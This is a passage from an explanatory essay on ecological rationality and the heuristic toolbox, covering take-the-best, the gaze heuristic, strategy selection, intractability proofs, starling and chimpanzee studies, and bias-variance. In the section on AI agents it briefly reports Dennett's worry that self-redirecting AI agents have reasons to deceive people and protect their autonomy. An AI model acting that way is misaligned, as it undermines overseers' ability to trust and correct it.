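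### Tallying and recognition

Tallying counts all the cues in favour of each option, ignoring how valid each cue is, and picks the option with more. Town B has two of the four features and Town A has one, so someone who tallies answers B. Someone with the same knowledge who uses take-the-best answers A, because they decide on the most valid cue that distinguishes the towns and ignore the rest.

The recognition heuristic needs even less information. If a person recognises one of two towns and not the other, they infer that the recognised one is larger. This often works, because people talk more about large towns. A person who has heard of every town cannot use it.

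Nordli and Todd (2022), in *Embodied and embedded ecological rationality*, show how the recognition heuristic can mislead. An American student who has heard of Tokyo and Nagasaki but not of Yokohama will correctly say that Tokyo is larger than Yokohama. The student will use the same rule to say, wrongly, that Nagasaki is larger than Yokohama, Japan's second-largest city. The student has no sign that the rule works for the first question but fails for the second.

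Other tools on the usual lists include imitating the majority and imitating whoever is most successful.

### The gaze heuristic

A fielder using the gaze heuristic runs so that the angle between the ground and the line from eye to ball stays constant. Gigerenzer explains in *Embodied Heuristics* (2021) that this works once the ball is high in the air. Before that, the fielder should run so that the image of the ball rises at a constant rate. If the image rises faster and faster, the ball will land behind the fielder, who has to run back. If it rises more and more slowly, the ball will land in front, and the fielder has to run forward faster. Unlike someone comparing towns, the fielder keeps checking the same cue until the catch.

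Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) write in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* that dogs catch flying objects in the same way. Hawks use a version that works in three dimensions. A hawk chasing a duck heads for a point in front of it and keeps constant the angle between its own course and the line to the duck. If the hawk instead flew straight at an equally fast duck and turned whenever the duck turned, it would end up trailing behind. Researchers who mounted cameras on hawks' heads found that the birds keep this angle constant when intercepting moving prey and fly straight only at prey that keeps still.

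Bats do the same with sound. A hunting bat emits clicks and steers by the direction of the echoes, clicking more often as it closes in. Moths have evolved ears that hear the clicks, and when the clicks peak at about 200 a second, the moth freezes and drops out of the bat's path. Dragonflies also keep a flying insect at a nearly constant bearing as they approach it, but they seem to go beyond this simple rule by predicting how the prey and their own bodies will move.

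How well the rule works depends on the body that uses it. According to Gigerenzer, birds of prey can correct their course about 200 times a second, and humans about 10 times. Even a pursuer that follows the rule perfectly can lose prey that is able to correct its course more often. Machines can also follow the rule. The Sidewinder missile, for example, steers to keep its angle to a heat source constant.

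A strategy shared by a fielder, a hawk and a missile helps an account of intelligence that favours no species, because investigators can use it to compare them without relying on human test scores. The shared rule does not show that the agents have anything else in common. As Gigerenzer points out, two species may have inherited it from a common ancestor or arrived at it separately.

### A mechanism that vertebrates share

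Nordli and Todd argue that vertebrates, at least, share the machinery for running such rules. Their evidence starts with how the brain selects movements. In outline, a mammal's cortex forms a goal and a plan for reaching it. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, block most movements most of the time but release those in the plan. The thalamus, which relays signals between the basal ganglia and the cortex, then excites the cortex's motor areas, which move the muscles. Species without such a cortex have an equivalent circuit. Even in the lamprey, a jawless fish whose ancestors split from those of humans about 560 million years ago, the basal ganglia select movements in the same way.

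The circuit also learns. When a sequence of movements achieves its goal, a dopamine signal strengthens the link between the sequence, the goal and the surroundings. After enough repetitions, the sequence becomes a habit, and the familiar surroundings trigger the whole sequence.

Nordli and Todd describe an experiment in which rats ran a T-shaped maze where a tone indicated which arm held chocolate. At first, the recorded cells in the basal ganglia fired constantly and chaotically. As the rats mastered the maze, the firing concentrated at the beginning and end of each run. When the experimenters made the tone unreliable, the chaotic firing returned. When they made it reliable again, the orderly pattern came back quickly. The rats seem to have kept the old routine while it was useless and resumed it when it became useful again, much as an agent with a toolbox should.

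Nordli and Todd then treat a heuristic as a habit whose steps are mental. Someone choosing among 14 restaurants might keep the three that serve sushi and then pick the cheapest. This is a sequence of operations aimed at a goal, and the same circuit could learn it by trial and error. The idea is plausible because the circuit has a part in human language and other cognition. But most of the case for heuristics in particular is that one general model describes both habits and heuristics, and such a model would describe many other things too. Showing that the basal ganglia select between take-the-best and tallying would require recordings from people using those heuristics. The gaze heuristic can in any case run on different machinery, since dragonflies use it and are not vertebrates.

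### Knowing which tool to use

Take-the-best and tallying give different answers about the two towns, so a person who has both needs some way to choose between them. Psychologists call this the strategy selection problem. At the Santa Fe workshop, Galesic and Dennett both saw solving this problem as the core of general intelligence. In the summary by Millhouse and colleagues, Galesic described general intelligence as a kind of thinking about thinking, in which an agent examines a problem, finds a good way to represent it, and picks a suitable tool. Dennett accepted that choosing carefully takes longer than reacting, and suggested a compromise in which the agent uses one simple rule automatically, watches for signs that it is failing, and switches when they appear.

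The view is attractive, but it depends on where one draws the line between choosing a tool and using it. The hawk flies straight at prey that keeps still and uses the gaze heuristic on prey that moves. One observer could say it has two tools and chooses between them, another could say it has one tool with two branches, and both would predict the same flights. Dennett must therefore mean more than a fixed switch. An agent shows the ability he has in mind when it picks a good tool for a problem that neither evolution nor its own training has already matched to one.

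Nordli and Todd think their circuit makes the selection problem much simpler. An agent learns by trial and error which sequence works in which surroundings, and when it recognises the surroundings, it runs the sequence. But recognising the surroundings is often the hard part. The student who went wrong about Nagasaki saw what looked like a familiar kind of question and used the rule that had worked before.

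The psychologists Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto turned learning from reinforcement into a precise theory in 2006. In its simplest form, the agent holds an expectancy *q(i)* for each tool *i*, and chooses a tool with a probability equal to its share of the total. It then adds the payoff *r(i)* to the expectancy of the tool it used:

$$P_t(i)=\frac{q_t(i)}{\sum_j q_t(j)},\qquad q_{t+1}(i)=q_t(i)+r_t(i)$$

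Suppose an agent starts with an expectancy of 10 for both take-the-best and tallying, and a heuristic gains one point for each right answer and loses one for each wrong answer. If take-the-best is right 8 times in 10 and tallying 6 times in 10, then after ten uses of each the expectancies are 16 and 12. The agent now chooses take-the-best 57% of the time, and its preference will keep growing. Rieskamp and Otto had people repeatedly judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. People who received feedback moved towards whichever strategy the environment favoured, take-the-best or weighing all the cues.

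An agent that learns this way reacts slowly to change. Suppose the expectancy of take-the-best has reached 400 when the environment changes, and the heuristic is now right only 4 times in 10. Its expectancy then falls by about 20 points in every hundred uses, so the agent will keep using it for a very long time. Forgetting old payoffs would help, but an agent that forgets quickly also learns less from a stable environment.

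In 2016, the philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn addressed the problem of changing environments by studying meta-induction, in which an agent records how well each tool has predicted and bases its own predictions on these records. An agent that always follows the tool with the best record so far can be wrong every time, even when each tool is right half the time. This happens if two tools take turns being right and the agent favours the first whenever their records are level. The first tool fails and the second succeeds, so the agent switches to the second, which then fails while the first succeeds. Their records are level again, and the cycle repeats. An opponent who has worked out the agent's method could produce this pattern on purpose.

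Schurz and Thorn's remedy is to average the tools' predictions, giving more weight to tools that have outperformed the agent so far. If scores lie between 0 and 1, then with *m* tools and *n* rounds the agent's average score falls short of the best tool's by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

With four tools, this is 0.1 after 400 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000. The guarantee holds however the environment changes. Other methods can do better in particular environments, but only by giving up the guarantee. So even the choice of a selection method depends partly on the environment.

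At the Santa Fe workshop, David Wolpert described a related technique called stacking, in which another model takes the predictions of several models as input and learns to correct their typical errors. Millhouse and colleagues report that stacking routinely beats the best single model.

Both methods need predictions that the agent can combine, such as forecasts of the chance of rain. Some actions cannot be combined in this way. A bird, for example, cannot perch on a leaf and chase a fly at the same moment. Both methods also require the agent to see how every tool would have done. In Rieskamp and Otto's theory, the agent learns only about the tool it tried, which is closer to the position of most animals. Neither theory helps an agent whose tools are all bad.

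### Explaining anything after the fact

A psychologist with a large toolbox of heuristics can explain almost any behaviour. If a person says that Town A is larger, the psychologist can say they used take-the-best, and if they say Town B, that they tallied. Adding more heuristics makes such explanations easier to find and less informative, and no behaviour can then prove the theory wrong.

The best reply is that each heuristic describes a process, so it predicts more than the final answer. An experimenter could put the facts about the two towns on face-down cards. Someone using take-the-best would turn over the cards for the capital and the football team, then stop, while someone using tallying would turn over all eight.

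Gigerenzer makes the same comparison for catching a ball. If players worked out the landing point, they would run there at full speed in a straight line, wait for the ball, and know where it was going to land. If they used the gaze heuristic, the angle of their gaze would control their speed, they would catch the ball while running, their path would sometimes curve slightly, and they would not need to know the landing point. Experiments support all four predictions of the gaze heuristic.

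This reply is a stronger defense of single heuristics than of the toolbox. Evidence that outfielders use the gaze heuristic does not establish when people in general will switch from one rule to another. To establish that, a researcher has to state the selection rule before seeing the choices, as Rieskamp and Otto's theory requires, and count every heuristic in the toolbox as extra freedom to fit the data.

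Rich and colleagues also warn that researchers choose both the task and the environment in the many published examples of successful heuristics, and that a clever person can usually find a simple rule that does well in a setting chosen for it. For example, betting on the more famous player works where fame correlates with winning. The examples therefore show that some heuristics suit particular environments, but they are weak evidence that people rely on heuristics for most of what they do.

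### How hard it is to find a good toolbox

The usual explanation for an agent's toolbox is that evolution, culture and learning fitted it to the environment over a long time. Rich and colleagues examine this explanation mathematically. In their model, a situation is a list of features that are present or absent, and some actions in each situation are satisfactory. A heuristic is a fast-and-frugal tree, an ordered list of cues with an action attached to each. The agent takes the action attached to the first cue that is present, or a default action if none is. The selector is the same kind of tree, with heuristics in place of actions.

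If *S* is the set of situations, *T(s)* the action that toolbox *T* picks in situation *s*, and *D(s)* the set of satisfactory actions there, the ecological rationality of the toolbox is the share of situations that it handles satisfactorily:

$$er(T)=\frac{|\{s\in S : T(s)\in D(s)\}|}{|S|}$$

This is an expected payoff in which a satisfactory action scores 1, any other scores 0, and every situation is equally likely. Unlike the measure of fit described earlier, it does not correct for chance.

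With ten actions and ten features, there are 4.3 × 10⁴⁵ possible toolboxes. With 40 features, there are 6.0 × 10⁸⁶, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. A set this large is not necessarily hard to search. A route planner, for example, finds the shortest way across a country without trying every road.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*². They call it intractable if every method needs time that grows faster than that, for example as 2ⁿ. For a problem of size 60, 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁸ steps, which would take more than 30 million years at a thousand steps a second. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe no fast method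 exists for any NP-hard problem.

Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018), in *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, proved that finding a toolbox of limited size that reaches a set level of ecological rationality is NP-hard. Rich and colleagues then showed that the problem remains NP-hard even when a good toolbox is guaranteed to exist. It also remains NP-hard when the toolbox contains only one heuristic, so the difficulty does not come from choosing among tools. The same is true when there are only two actions, one of them satisfactory in each situation. This last result can matter only for levels above one half, because an agent can get half the situations right by always taking the action that is satisfactory more often.

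Their most surprising result is that adjusting a good toolbox can be hard even when only a single feature, action or situation changes. If such adjustments were always easy, one could start with a trivial environment, add one element at a time, adjust the toolbox at each step, and so quickly build a good toolbox for any environment that allows one. But that would solve the original problem, which is known to be hard, so the small adjustments must be hard too. A small change in the world can therefore require a rebuilt toolbox, and an agent that improves only by small steps can get stuck with a bad one.

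One reply from defenders of the toolbox is that evolution was lucky. Rich and colleagues compare this to explaining a hundred tails in a row by saying that a fair coin happened to land that way. Since the environment keeps changing, evolution would also have to be lucky repeatedly. Another reply is that people and animals obviously have good heuristics, which may be true but does not explain how they came to have them.

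The most promising reply is that NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It rules out a fast method that works for every environment the model allows, but a real wood or savannah may be much easier than the worst of these. Rich and colleagues accept this and conclude that researchers must find out which features of real environments make adaptation tractable, and prove that they do, because intuition has been unreliable here.

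These results remove an advantage that the toolbox seemed to have over rival theories, but they don't put it behind them. Gigerenzer and others had argued that Bayesian models of the mind are implausible because the calculations are NP-hard, while anyone can follow a simple heuristic. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) considers the toolbox alongside two other proposals, that the mind makes the best use of limited computing power and that it consists of many specialised modules. All three make thinking tractable by shifting part of the burden to evolution.

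The damage to an account of intelligence is limited, because an investigator can measure how well a bird's strategies fit a wood without knowing how the bird acquired them. But if recovering fit after a change is a sign of intelligence, the result about slow change matters a great deal. If most computer scientists are right about NP-hard problems, no agent can recover quickly from every small change, even when a good toolbox is available. Anyone who claims that an agent adapts well therefore has to say which kinds of change it adapts to.

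### Artificial agents that choose their tools

Galesic also applied the idea of tool choice to artificial intelligence, saying in 2021 that the field had many good tools for narrow tasks but few strategies for selecting and applying them. This no longer describes AI systems accurately. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o3 model, released in April 2025, to decide when to search the web or run code. When the company launched GPT-5 that August, a router sent each request to either a fast model or a slower, more deliberate one. By 2026, AI agents routinely chose which programs to run and which parts of a job to hand to other models.

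The router failed for part of launch day, which accidentally tested how much selection matters. The models themselves had not changed, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the failure had made GPT-5 seem much less capable.

Dennett advised against building agents that can monitor and redirect themselves, because he thought such agents have reasons to deceive people and protect their own autonomy. He wanted AI systems to propose strategies and people to choose among them, but developers have largely built agents that choose for themselves.

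Agents now choose tools, but they may not choose well. A fair test would keep the tools fixed and vary only how they are chosen. It could compare the agent's results with those from picking tools at random, always using the single tool that works best overall, and using the best tool for each case. An agent that did no better than the best single tool would have gained nothing from being able to choose.

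*Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (Fu and Sridharan, August 2026) takes an ecological rationality approach to working out what a person means by a vague request. Its agent operates in a simulated home with 66 objects. Suppose the agent has just put a book on the table and hears only "Could you switch on ...". It first uses logical rules to discard everything it cannot switch on, which leaves a lamp, a television and a microwave. It then scores each one on how well it suits the situation, how recently it came up, and what this user has tended to do before. The lamp gets 0.42, the television 0.24 and the microwave 0.19. The agent switches on the lamp because it leads by a wide margin, but would have asked the user if the lead had been narrow.

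Fu and Sridharan describe the scoring as a mixture of the recognition heuristic and weighted tallying. On 3,000 vague commands, the system picked the right object 62.7% of the time when it was not allowed to ask for clarification. GPT-5.1, given the same history of each user, was right 30.9% of the time, or 35.9% when the logical rules had first removed the impossible options. When both could ask, the system asked less often than GPT-5.1 (26.6% of the time, compared with about 46%) and was still more accurate.

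These are large differences, but the comparison favours the new system in some ways. The experimenters constructed the sessions so that each user had consistent habits that differed from other users' habits, which made a user's history informative. The heuristics are designed to use this kind of regularity. When the agent used the wrong person's history, its accuracy fell to 16.0%, below the 26.4% it reached with no user history. GPT-5.1 was also no longer OpenAI's newest model by then. Weighted tallying is less frugal than simple tallying, since the system learns its weights from data and uses 2,508 combinations of object features.

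The experiment is good evidence that a tool built for an environment can beat a more general one there, but it doesn't test the choice among tools, because the system runs the same procedure on every command and its only choice of method is whether to act or ask. Fu and Sridharan's long-term aim is to build a toolbox that contains both simple heuristics and large language models, with an agent that matches the features of a problem to the right kind of tool.

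## Which environment an agent is judged in

Every claim about fit has to name an environment, and the choice of environment can make the same behaviour look clever or foolish. This happened with Fu and Sridharan's household agent when it had to work from the wrong person's history.

*Connecting behavioural biologists and psychologists* (Hutchinson and Gigerenzer, 2005) describes a bee that feeds from two species of flower and switches to the other species after a certain number of empty flowers in a row. A lone bee that follows this rule collects less nectar than it could. But when many bees compete for the nectar, the rule spreads them out so that no bee would gain by switching. An experimenter who isolates a bee to study it therefore removes the competitors that make its rule a good one.

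An investigator has at least four environments to choose from. For a starling that researchers caught as an adult and now keep in a laboratory, they are:

- The test situation: a panel of lit keys that sometimes deliver food.
- The bird's present surroundings: an indoor cage, a cage partner, and a few hours of free food every afternoon.
- The surroundings in which it learned: the countryside where it grew up, and later the cage.
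- The surroundings in which its ancestors evolved: the places where natural selection shaped the way starlings look for food.

For a language model, the comparable choice is between the setting of its training and the setting of its use.

### Starlings and useless information

Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, let starlings choose between two keys. One key led to food 20% of the time and changed colour as soon as the bird pecked it, showing whether food was coming. The other led to food 50% of the time and changed to one of two colours that predicted nothing. With either key, the outcome came after ten seconds, and nothing the bird did could change it or shorten the wait. The information was therefore useless, and a bird that wanted food should have pecked the uninformative key.

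The six birds in the analysis came to choose the informative key 99.9% of the time and so lost 60% of the food they could have had. Pecking at random would have brought food on 35% of trials, and always choosing the better key would have brought it on 50%, so their fit in this test was about −1, the lowest possible score. When the researchers cut the informative key's chance of food to 10%, the birds still chose it and lost 80% of the available food. Their preference weakened only at 5% and reversed at zero.

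The birds understood what the colours meant. When the researchers let them choose between the colours directly, they picked the one that signalled food over the unpredictable ones 83 to 89% of the time, and the one that signalled no food only 4 to 6% of the time.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the preference by comparing the keys with prey. Suppose a hunter spends time *s* searching and time *t* on a chase, catches the prey with probability *p*, and then spends time *h* handling it. If the hunter cannot tell how a chase will end, it has to finish every one. If it learns at once that the prey will escape, it can give up, and failed chases cost it almost nothing. The food it gains per unit of time from uninformative prey (*N*) and informative prey (*I*) is then

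$$R_N=\frac{p_N}{s+t+p_N h},\qquad R_I=\frac{p_I}{s+p_I(t+h)}$$

Vasconcelos and colleagues also expect the hunter to leave out the search time, *s*, because animals seem to value a cue by comparing it with the background, and all the options share the same search time. Without *s*, informative prey yields 1/(*t* + *h*), however rarely the hunter catches it, and uninformative prey always yields less. A bird that valued the keys this way would prefer the informative one at almost any odds, as the starlings did.

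A second experiment tested this account. For one group, the informative key showed its colour only at the end of the ten seconds, so the birds were uncertain for equally long with either key. They almost never chose the informative one. For another group, the researchers removed the colour that signalled food and kept the one that signalled no food. This should have ended the birds' preference if it came only from enjoying the rare signal of food. These birds at first favoured the key with the better odds, but within 14 sessions they were choosing the informative key 97.7% of the time.

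The explanation needs more than usable information, however. Setting *R_I* above *R_N* shows that informative prey is the better choice only if

$$s<\frac{p_I\,t\,(1-p_N)}{p_N-p_I}$$

With the laboratory's figures, this means a search of less than about 3.3 seconds, but the pause between trials was 25 seconds. If a search took that long, and ignoring handling time, uninformative prey would bring in nearly twice as much food, even if the bird could abandon a hopeless chase.

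The account therefore also depends on a claim about how foragers encounter prey. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that wild foragers mostly meet prey one at a time and decide whether to pursue each one or keep searching. A bird foraging this way seldom has to give up one prey for another, and it can rank kinds of prey correctly without counting the search time. The birds' behaviour supports this, because how quickly they accepted each key when it was lit alone predicted which they chose when both were lit.

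The reference environment is thus a world in which a hunter can abandon a chase and usually meets one prey at a time. This assumption is plausible for starlings, but the experiment did not test it. Since the birds were adults from the wild, the experiment also cannot show whether they inherited the preference or acquired it while hunting.

The explanation also does not raise the birds' score in the laboratory. They had up to 420 trials a day, and the group without the food colour did worse as it learned more. If intelligence includes adapting again after the environment changes, the starlings' failure to do so here counts against them.

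### Optimality models and the toolbox

Vasconcelos and colleagues use their result to defend optimality models, in which a biologist calculates the behaviour that would bring the greatest gain in a stated environment. Gigerenzer and the economist Reinhard Selten had written that bounded rationality "dispenses with optimization". Vasconcelos and colleagues accept that no bird calculates an optimum while it hunts. But natural selection has favoured better strategies over many generations, so the calculation can help a biologist work out what selection would have produced. An animal's departure from the prediction may reveal something the model left out.

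Ten years earlier, in *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb*, Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) had explained that they did not take this approach because in many real problems nobody can calculate the optimum. They give the example of choosing a partner with whom to have children, where it is impossible to list all the outcomes, let alone their probabilities. Biologists get round this by finding the optimum for a simplified environment, but that solution may do badly in the real one. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer admit that their own simulations of heuristics have the same weakness.

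Another objection is that showing a behavior is optimal doesn't explain the process that produces it. The wasp *Polistes dominulus* builds its nest from six-sided cells. If wasps were only saving material, 155 arrangements of the first cells would be equally good, yet observers have found only 18, and not all of those are the most compact. A rule for where the wasp puts the next cell explains these 18 arrangements better than saving material does.

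The two sides agree more than they appear to in this exchange. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer use optimality models to find out which features of an environment matter and to judge how good a heuristic is. They also say they would not generally expect such models to fit behaviour in strange laboratory environments, which is roughly what happened with the starlings.

The starling study partly supports both sides. The standard optimality calculation predicted the wrong key, and it predicted the right one only after the researchers left out the time the birds spend searching and the time they spend waiting for food they know will not come. With those omissions, the calculation is itself a heuristic. But the optimality model led the researchers to delay the signal, and a list of heuristics alone would not have done so. A single task cannot settle the remaining dispute over whether such shortcuts are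 separate tools for particular problems, as the toolbox view holds, or products of general learning mechanisms, as Vasconcelos and colleagues believe.

### Measuring another species' environment

Investigators can measure an animal's natural environment rather than assume what it is like. In *Reflections of the social environment in chimpanzee memory*, Stevens, Marewski and colleagues (2016) measured part of chimpanzees' natural environment and used the measurements to predict how chimpanzees forget.

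They followed a method that the psychologist John Anderson calls rational analysis. The investigator states the goal of a mental process, measures the relevant environment, notes the agent's limits, and works out what process would serve the goal best. Anderson and Lael Schooler had applied it to human memory by counting words in *New York Times* headlines. Words that had appeared more often or more recently in the previous 100 days were more likely to appear the next day. People likewise best remember what they have met often and recently, which is also what they are most likely to need again.

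Stevens and colleagues treated meetings with other chimpanzees as the relevant events for a chimpanzee, since each meeting calls for knowledge of rank, kinship and past behaviour. Field assistants had followed the Kanyawara community in Uganda from 1988 to 2006, noting every 15 minutes which animals were in a party. The records covered 143 chimpanzees on 4,695 days. About 90% of the possible entries were missing, but 4.9 million usable observations of pairs remained.

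If two chimpanzees had met on *n* of the previous 15 days, their chance of meeting on the next day was close to

$$P=0.14+0.05\,n$$

A pair that had met on two of those days had a 24% chance of meeting again, and a pair that had met on ten had a 64% chance. The time since the last meeting mattered too. Stevens and colleagues compared two curves for it, where *t* is the number of days since that meeting:

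$$P=c\,t^{-d}\quad\text{(power)},\qquad P=c\,e^{-dt}\quad\text{(exponential)}$$

An exponential curve falls by the same proportion every day, as would happen if the animals moved at random. A power curve falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. The power curve fit the data better, scoring 84.2 against the exponential curve's 98.2 on a measure where lower is better.

Stevens and colleagues therefore predicted that chimpanzees' memories would also fade along a power curve. They tested this on data from three older experiments in which captive chimpanzees saw an object, waited, and then had to pick it from a pair. The power curve again did better, by 53.9 to 62.3.

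Captive chimpanzees usually live in constant contact with the same companions, so they could not have learned from their own social lives how often wild chimpanzees meet. Stevens and colleagues take this as evidence that natural selection fitted chimpanzee memory to the wild environment. If they are right, the captive animals' memory suits their ancestors' surroundings better than their own.

The evidence is suggestive, but the two curves matched only in general shape, and power curves are common in nature. The captive animals might also have learned a similar pattern from other events, such as visits by keepers. A species with a different social life would provide a harder test. Baboons stay with their group all the time, so the number of days since the last meeting should be of little use to them. If their memories faded along the same curve as chimpanzees', social contact would be a poor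 explanation for that curve.

### Whose cues?

Even these careful measurements depended on how people defined a meeting. Two chimpanzees counted as having met if a person recorded them in the same party. But the field assistants often found the chimpanzees by their calls, and a chimpanzee can presumably also tell from a call that a companion is near. Recording who heard whom might have produced a different curve.

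The strongest objection to the ecological account is that it can reintroduce a human standard for judging other animals. Researchers describe an environment by its cues, and they tend to pick cues that humans notice. They may then score other animals on how well they use those cues.

Felin and Koenderink (2022), in *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness*, base their version of this objection on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of the *Umwelt*, the world as a particular animal perceives it. Bees see ultraviolet light that people can't, so a flower that looks plain to a botanist may look patterned to a bee. Felin and Koenderink complain that scientists often assume other species divide the world into the same objects and cues as humans do.

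What an animal notices also depends on what it is looking for. Von Uexküll called this a search image. A frog hunting crickets responds to a certain kind of movement rather than to the cricket itself, and a person looking for lost keys overlooks much larger objects in the room. Felin and Koenderink argue that research on heuristics skips the step of deciding what to look for. In its best-known task, which was to compare the populations of German cities, researchers supplied nine yes-or-no facts about each city. Take-the-best gives an order for checking such facts, but someone must first decide that it is worth knowing whether a city has a football team. In most real situations, the possible cues are endless and nobody has listed them.

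Nordli, Todd and Gigerenzer had answered an earlier form of the objection in Chater and colleagues' debate. They hold that ecological rationality already concerns the environment as the organism experiences it, and that perception has to be useful but need not be complete. Their best example is the ant *Leptothorax albipennis*, which cannot directly measure the size of a possible nest. The ant walks around the cavity leaving a scent trail, leaves, then returns and walks a different path. The more often it crosses its old trail, the smaller the nest. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer report that halving the area of a nest made the crossings 1.96 times as frequent. The cue is therefore accurate, although a person looking into the crack would not notice it.

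Nordli, Todd and Gigerenzer add that all animals have to find food, avoid predators and reproduce. Two species may solve such a problem in the same way even if they perceive the world differently, and researchers can test whether they do.

Replying in the same debate, Felin, Koenderink and Joachim Krueger objected that "heuristics merely give the perceptual problem a new name", because a rule such as "check the most valid cue first" does not explain why an animal treats one feature as a cue and ignores another. They are right that the toolbox contains no general theory of where cues come from. But researchers can discover a cue outside human experience without such a theory, as they did with the ant.

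Researchers can find out which features of its environment an animal responds to by changing one at a time and watching what the animal does. The biologist Niko Tinbergen studied wasps that hunt bees. A hunting wasp first approached a small moving object, then checked its scent from downwind, and only then jumped on it. The wasps ignored a motionless dead bee even when it had the right smell, but they approached and smelled a moving object that looked nothing like a bee. Wasps of the same kind recognised landmarks very well by sight when flying home, so a researcher who had tested only their hunting would have wrongly concluded that they saw badly.

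Agents with different senses and possible actions face different tasks, even in the same place and with the same goal. Agre and Horswill's *Lifeworld Analysis* offers a way to include these differences in the description of an environment. For example, a cupboard or the space under a chair means something different to a cat than to a person in the same kitchen. An investigator should therefore describe situations by the differences the agent can detect and act on, and compare its performance with the best known result from agents with the same senses.

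This allowance needs a limit, or every failure could be blamed on the agent's environment. The starlings could tell the colours apart and knew what each one meant. Their loss came from how they used that knowledge, so it counts against their strategy.

### Traits that arose for something else

Choosing the ancestral environment brings a further difficulty, because a trait that works well now may have arisen for another reason or for none. Biologists call such a trait an exaptation. Feathers first kept animals warm and later helped them fly. The gaps between the skull bones of young mammals are a by-product of growth, but they make birth easier.

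*More Thumbs Than Rules* (Mastrogiorgio, Felin and colleagues, 2022) applies this to heuristics. The gaze heuristic helps a goalkeeper reach a ball, but it is far older than football. It may have evolved for catching prey before people used it in sport and in landing aircraft. Or it may have begun as a by-product of a link between sight and movement that had not been selected for pursuit. Mastrogiorgio and colleagues present both histories as speculation, and argue that success at a task cannot show which is true.

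Hutchinson and Gigerenzer had already conceded most of this. They wrote that it would be a weak argument to find a heuristic that people use, look for an environment where it works, and declare it an adaptation to that environment. They compared this to the old claim that flamingos are pink to hide against the sunset. Their definition of ecological rationality implies nothing about a heuristic's origins. Mastrogiorgio and colleagues therefore ask why anyone should speak of an *adaptive* toolbox.

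The complaint about the name is fair, but it does not affect how fit is measured. A hawk that keeps a constant angle to a duck catches the duck whatever the rule's history. Exaptation does weaken explanations that start from a behaviour and infer a lost environment in which it would have made sense. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer suggest that a claim of adaptation requires, at a minimum, evidence that the animal generally uses the rule only where it works well and better than the alternatives. For the starlings, getting that evidence would mean watching them hunt in the wild.

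People and animals have to cope with their present surroundings, even when an ancestral explanation of their behaviour is well supported. Human colour vision adjusts well to changes in daylight but fails under sodium street lamps. Evolutionary psychologists reasonably say that studying colour vision under such lamps would not have shown anyone how it works. Keith Stanovich replies, in his part of Chater and colleagues' debate, that the failure would matter a great deal if people's welfare depended on judging colours under sodium light. He thinks modern life often puts people in a similar position, because advertisers and shops arrange cues to exploit quick reactions, and insurers and officials apply abstract rules without regard to a person's story.

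The ancestral environment is the right one for explaining how a strategy arose, provided there is independent evidence of what that environment was like. The present environment is the right one for predicting how well the agent will do. Judging its intelligence also requires testing it in unfamiliar environments, chosen with its senses in mind, to see whether it can adjust. Stanovich quotes the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, who warned that in a rapidly changing world it is unclear what the relevant natural environment will be. In such a world, poor performance in an unfamiliar test matters more, because the agent may soon have to live in an environment just as unfamiliar.

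## Predictability: when ignoring information improves accuracy

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that a rule that ignores information can be more accurate on new cases than one that uses all of it, even if information is free and the agent has unlimited time to use it. Most decision theorists used to assume that a simple rule saves effort but loses accuracy. Which rule is more accurate depends largely on predictability, which is how far the available cues and past cases determine what will happen. Even an agent in an unfamiliar environment, with few past cases to learn from, may therefore do better by ignoring some of its information.

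### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians divide a rule's expected error into three parts. Suppose the outcome *y* varies around a true average *f*. An agent learns from a sample of past cases and predicts *ŷ*. A different sample would have led to a different prediction, so let *ȳ* be the average prediction over all samples of that size. The expected squared error on a new case is then

$$E\big[(y-\hat y)^2\big]=\underbrace{(\bar y-f)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{E\big[(\hat y-\bar y)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{E\big[(y-f)^2\big]}_{\text{noise}}$$

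Bias is how far off the rule is on average. Variance is how much its predictions depend on which cases the agent happened to see. Noise is the scatter in the outcomes, which no rule can remove. Tversky and Kahneman used "bias" differently, to mean a departure from logic or probability theory.

For example, suppose someone in a new job wants to predict how long tomorrow's journey to work will take. The true average is 32 minutes, with a noise of 36 (a typical deviation of 6 minutes). Predicting the average of the *n* journeys so far has no bias and a variance of 36/*n*. The person could instead ignore those journeys and always predict 30 minutes, the figure a route planner gives. This prediction is 2 minutes below the true average, so its squared bias is 4, but it has no variance.

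| Journeys so far | Rule | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Average so far | 0 | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| 4 | Always 30 | 4 | 0 | 36 | 40 |
| 36 | Average so far | 0 | 1 | 36 | 37 |
| 36 | Always 30 | 4 | 0 | 36 | 40 |

After four journeys the commuter does better to ignore their own experience, and after 36 they do better to use it. The two rules work equally well at nine journeys. If the journeys were twice as noisy, that would happen at 18, so ignoring experience stays the better rule for longer in a less predictable environment.

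The same thing happens when an agent has to learn a pattern instead of a single number. Gigerenzer and Brighton generated a year of temperatures from a cubic curve, added noise, and fitted curves of different complexity to samples of 30 observations. A curve of degree 10 can reproduce a cubic curve but a quadratic cannot, so the quadratic is biased. It still predicted new observations better, because the degree-10 curve also fitted the noise in each sample, which statisticians call overfitting.

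### Heuristics against regression

Multiple regression weights each cue so that the weighted sum matches past cases as closely as possible. In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others found that giving every cue the same weight, as in tallying, often predicted about as well. Distinguished listeners at conferences told Dawes that this was impossible. The comparison was slightly uneven because the researchers had tested regression, but not tallying, on new cases.

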